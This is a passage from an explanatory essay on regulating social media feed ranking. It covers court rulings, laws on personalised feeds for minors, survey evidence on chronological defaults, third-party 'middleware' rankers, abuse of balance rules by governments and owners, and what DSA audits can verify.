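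Many summaries overstate how much the ruling settled. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. It also left open whether the same protection extends to feeds that respond only to how users behave and apply no standards of the platform's own. A company that says its ranking only predicts what people want may therefore have a weaker free speech claim than one that acknowledges making editorial choices.

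A platform that successfully argues that its rankings are its own speech can be sued over them. In August 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, and that the law shielding platforms from liability for users' posts did not cover those recommendations.

States have had more success with laws about children. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent agrees. New York would still let minors see posts in chronological order from accounts they follow. In September 2025, an appeals court refused to block most of the California law, partly because it could not tell in the abstract whether every such feed is expressive. States can also use consumer law. Visser (2026), in *Meta treft miljardenschikking in zaak over verslavende apps*, reports that Meta agreed to pay states up to $16.68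 billion over claims that Facebook and Instagram are addictive to young people, and to introduce limits on use and stricter blocks at night. These laws and the settlement do not address the mix of opinions that users see.

A law requiring platforms to offer users a choice would probably fare better in American courts than one requiring diverse recommendations, since platforms could still recommend whatever they liked in their own feeds. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which senators first introduced in 2019, would have required such an option, but Congress has not passed it.

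### Would people use the choice?

Surveys suggest that many people want chronological feeds and tighter regulation. In the YouGov survey mentioned earlier, 46 per cent of respondents preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones, while more than a quarter preferred neither. Among the heaviest users, algorithmic feeds led by 44 per cent to 38. In the EU's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, 72 per cent of respondents wanted new binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. Among those who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted addictive features to be off by default. However, people who answer a Commission consultation are not typical of the public.

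Fewer people may use a chronological feed than say they prefer one. In the 2023 experiment on X described earlier, about 24 per cent of participants were already using the chronological feed when researchers recruited them, roughly half the share who told YouGov they prefer one. The surveys covered different people in different years, so the gap is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with most people's tendency to keep the setting they are given. Some may not care enough to change it, and others may not know that they can.

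The default feed therefore matters more than whether users can change it. We can illustrate this with YouGov's figures by assuming that a quarter of the people who dislike the default feed change it.

| | Left with a feed they don't prefer if the default is algorithmic | Left with a feed they don't prefer if the default is chronological |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Heaviest users | 28.5% | 33.0% |

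Weighting all users equally favours a chronological default, while weighting them by the hours they spend on the platform favours an algorithmic one. Platforms naturally weight by hours. A legislator has some reason to weight users equally, though it seems odd for the people who use social media least to have the most influence over its default. Asking everyone to choose when they open an account would avoid the problem, but it would add another banner.

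A court has ordered Meta to respect Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling, so Meta presumably knows how many have chosen it and how many kept it after a month. Articles 27 and 38 do not require platforms to publish such figures, but a short amendment could. Those figures would do more to settle the argument than another survey.

Even if many users switched feeds, echo chambers might not shrink. As noted earlier, the chronological feed was more one-sided than the algorithmic one for Democrats on X in 2023. The users in the deepest echo chambers are also the least likely to ask for a more varied feed. User choice is a good answer to the complaint that a company controls what people read, but it does little to stop people from reading only what they agree with.

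### Feeds written by outsiders

Two options give users little choice, particularly when the same company designs both. Bluesky lets outsiders write feeds, and people have made tens of thousands. Its software sends a request to the feed author's server, which returns an ordered list of posts for the app to display.

Many of these feeds gather posts on a subject, such as astronomy, or from a community. They give small groups of creators an audience, but a reader could subscribe to a dozen without seeing an opposing view. Most of the early feeds also ran on a single free service, SkyFeed, so control over ranking, which the system was meant to spread, could become concentrated there.

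On larger platforms, a company or charity could offer the same service if the platform gave it access. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed this in 2020 and called it "middleware". A user might pick a ranking made by a newspaper, a church or a university, and bridging or a deliberative news feed could compete for subscribers without the state endorsing either.

An outside ranking service faces considerable practical problems. It needs to see the posts it ranks, including those shared only with friends, whose writers may not have agreed to this. It also has to work quickly, and somebody must pay for it. If X offers about 1,700 candidate posts each time a person opens the feed, a service with a million users who open it ten times a day would have to rank 17 billion candidates daily. It could reuse its scores for popular posts, but it would still need money, most obviously from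 advertising.

Platforms can also refuse to work with outside ranking services. The browser extensions in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were, in effect, such services operating without permission, and they could not work on people's phones. In 2021 Facebook threatened legal action against Louis Barclay, whose tool emptied a user's feed by unfollowing everything. Ethan Zuckerman, a researcher who wanted to build a similar tool, asked an American court in 2024 to declare it lawful, but the judge dismissed the case because the tool didn't exist yet. Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires social media companies to let users move their data and connections to other services. Such laws would make the case for competition much stronger, because dissatisfied users could leave without losing touch with everyone.

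### Governments and owners as judges of balance

Governments have abused rules about balance. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later admitted that Democrats had used complaints under the fairness doctrine to harass right-wing radio stations. Hungary's 2010 media law required balanced reporting, and the ruling party's majority in parliament chose every member of the council that enforced it. China's rules on recommenders, in force since 2022, give users the right to switch off personalised recommendations, a right American law does not give them. The same rules require companies to promote mainstream values and spread "positive energy".

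Platform owners also have interests. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the reach of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of them drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. Musk denied that his posts had received an unusual boost. Outsiders could not check either account because the relevant data belonged to his company.

A government can impose its idea of balance on every platform at once and enforce it with fines, but in a democracy its rules are public, courts can overturn them and voters can remove the government. A platform's owner controls only that platform, though it may have hundreds of millions of users, and can change the ranking overnight without telling anyone. French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in 2025 into whether X had manipulated its algorithm, and X called the investigation politically motivated.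 Without reliable evidence about the ranking, outsiders could not tell whether the prosecutors' suspicion or X's accusation was justified.

This favours rules that limit the power of both platform owners and governments. Germany's approach makes an owner follow published criteria but doesn't dictate what they are, and a right to choose another feed lets people avoid the owner's preferences without having the government's imposed on them. A quota for political viewpoints gives the state much more power, because somebody has to decide which parties count and which posts belong to them. Only strong evidence of benefit would justify that power, and no field trial has yet tested such a quota.

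### What outside audits could verify

The DSA gives outsiders several ways to check a platform. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study risks such as harm to civic discourse. Regulators can also require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender.

A few people with phones can easily check whether a setting stays switched on, as Bits of Freedom did. It is harder to check whether a platform gives its owner's posts special treatment, since published code may omit the relevant part. But an auditor with access to the live system could run the same post through it under different authors' names and compare the scores.

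A viewpoint quota would be much harder to police. Suppose the law required 25 per cent of a person's political posts to come from the other side, and the auditor's software mislabelled the side of one post in ten. A platform that really showed 19 per cent would appear to show 0.19 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.1, or 25.2 per cent, and would pass. The auditor could correct for this if it knew the error rate, but the platform and the regulator would then argue about that rate. The auditor would also need each user's list, not just the platform's totals.

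Auditors should also ask for a dated record of changes to the ranking. A yearly inspection could miss temporary changes like Meta's emergency measures in 2020.

A regulator would need experiments to find out whether ranking affects polarisation, and platforms already run them. From 2016 Twitter kept about 1 per cent of its users on a chronological feed for comparison. Its researchers, led by Ferenc Huszár, reported in 2021 that the algorithmic feed boosted right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries they studied. They could measure this difference because they had a large comparison group over several years, but they could not explain it, and an unequal boost doesn't prove that anyone intended it. If platforms had to keep such groups and regularly ask their members how they feel about political opponents, researchers could begin to measure the slow effects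 that a three-month trial misses.
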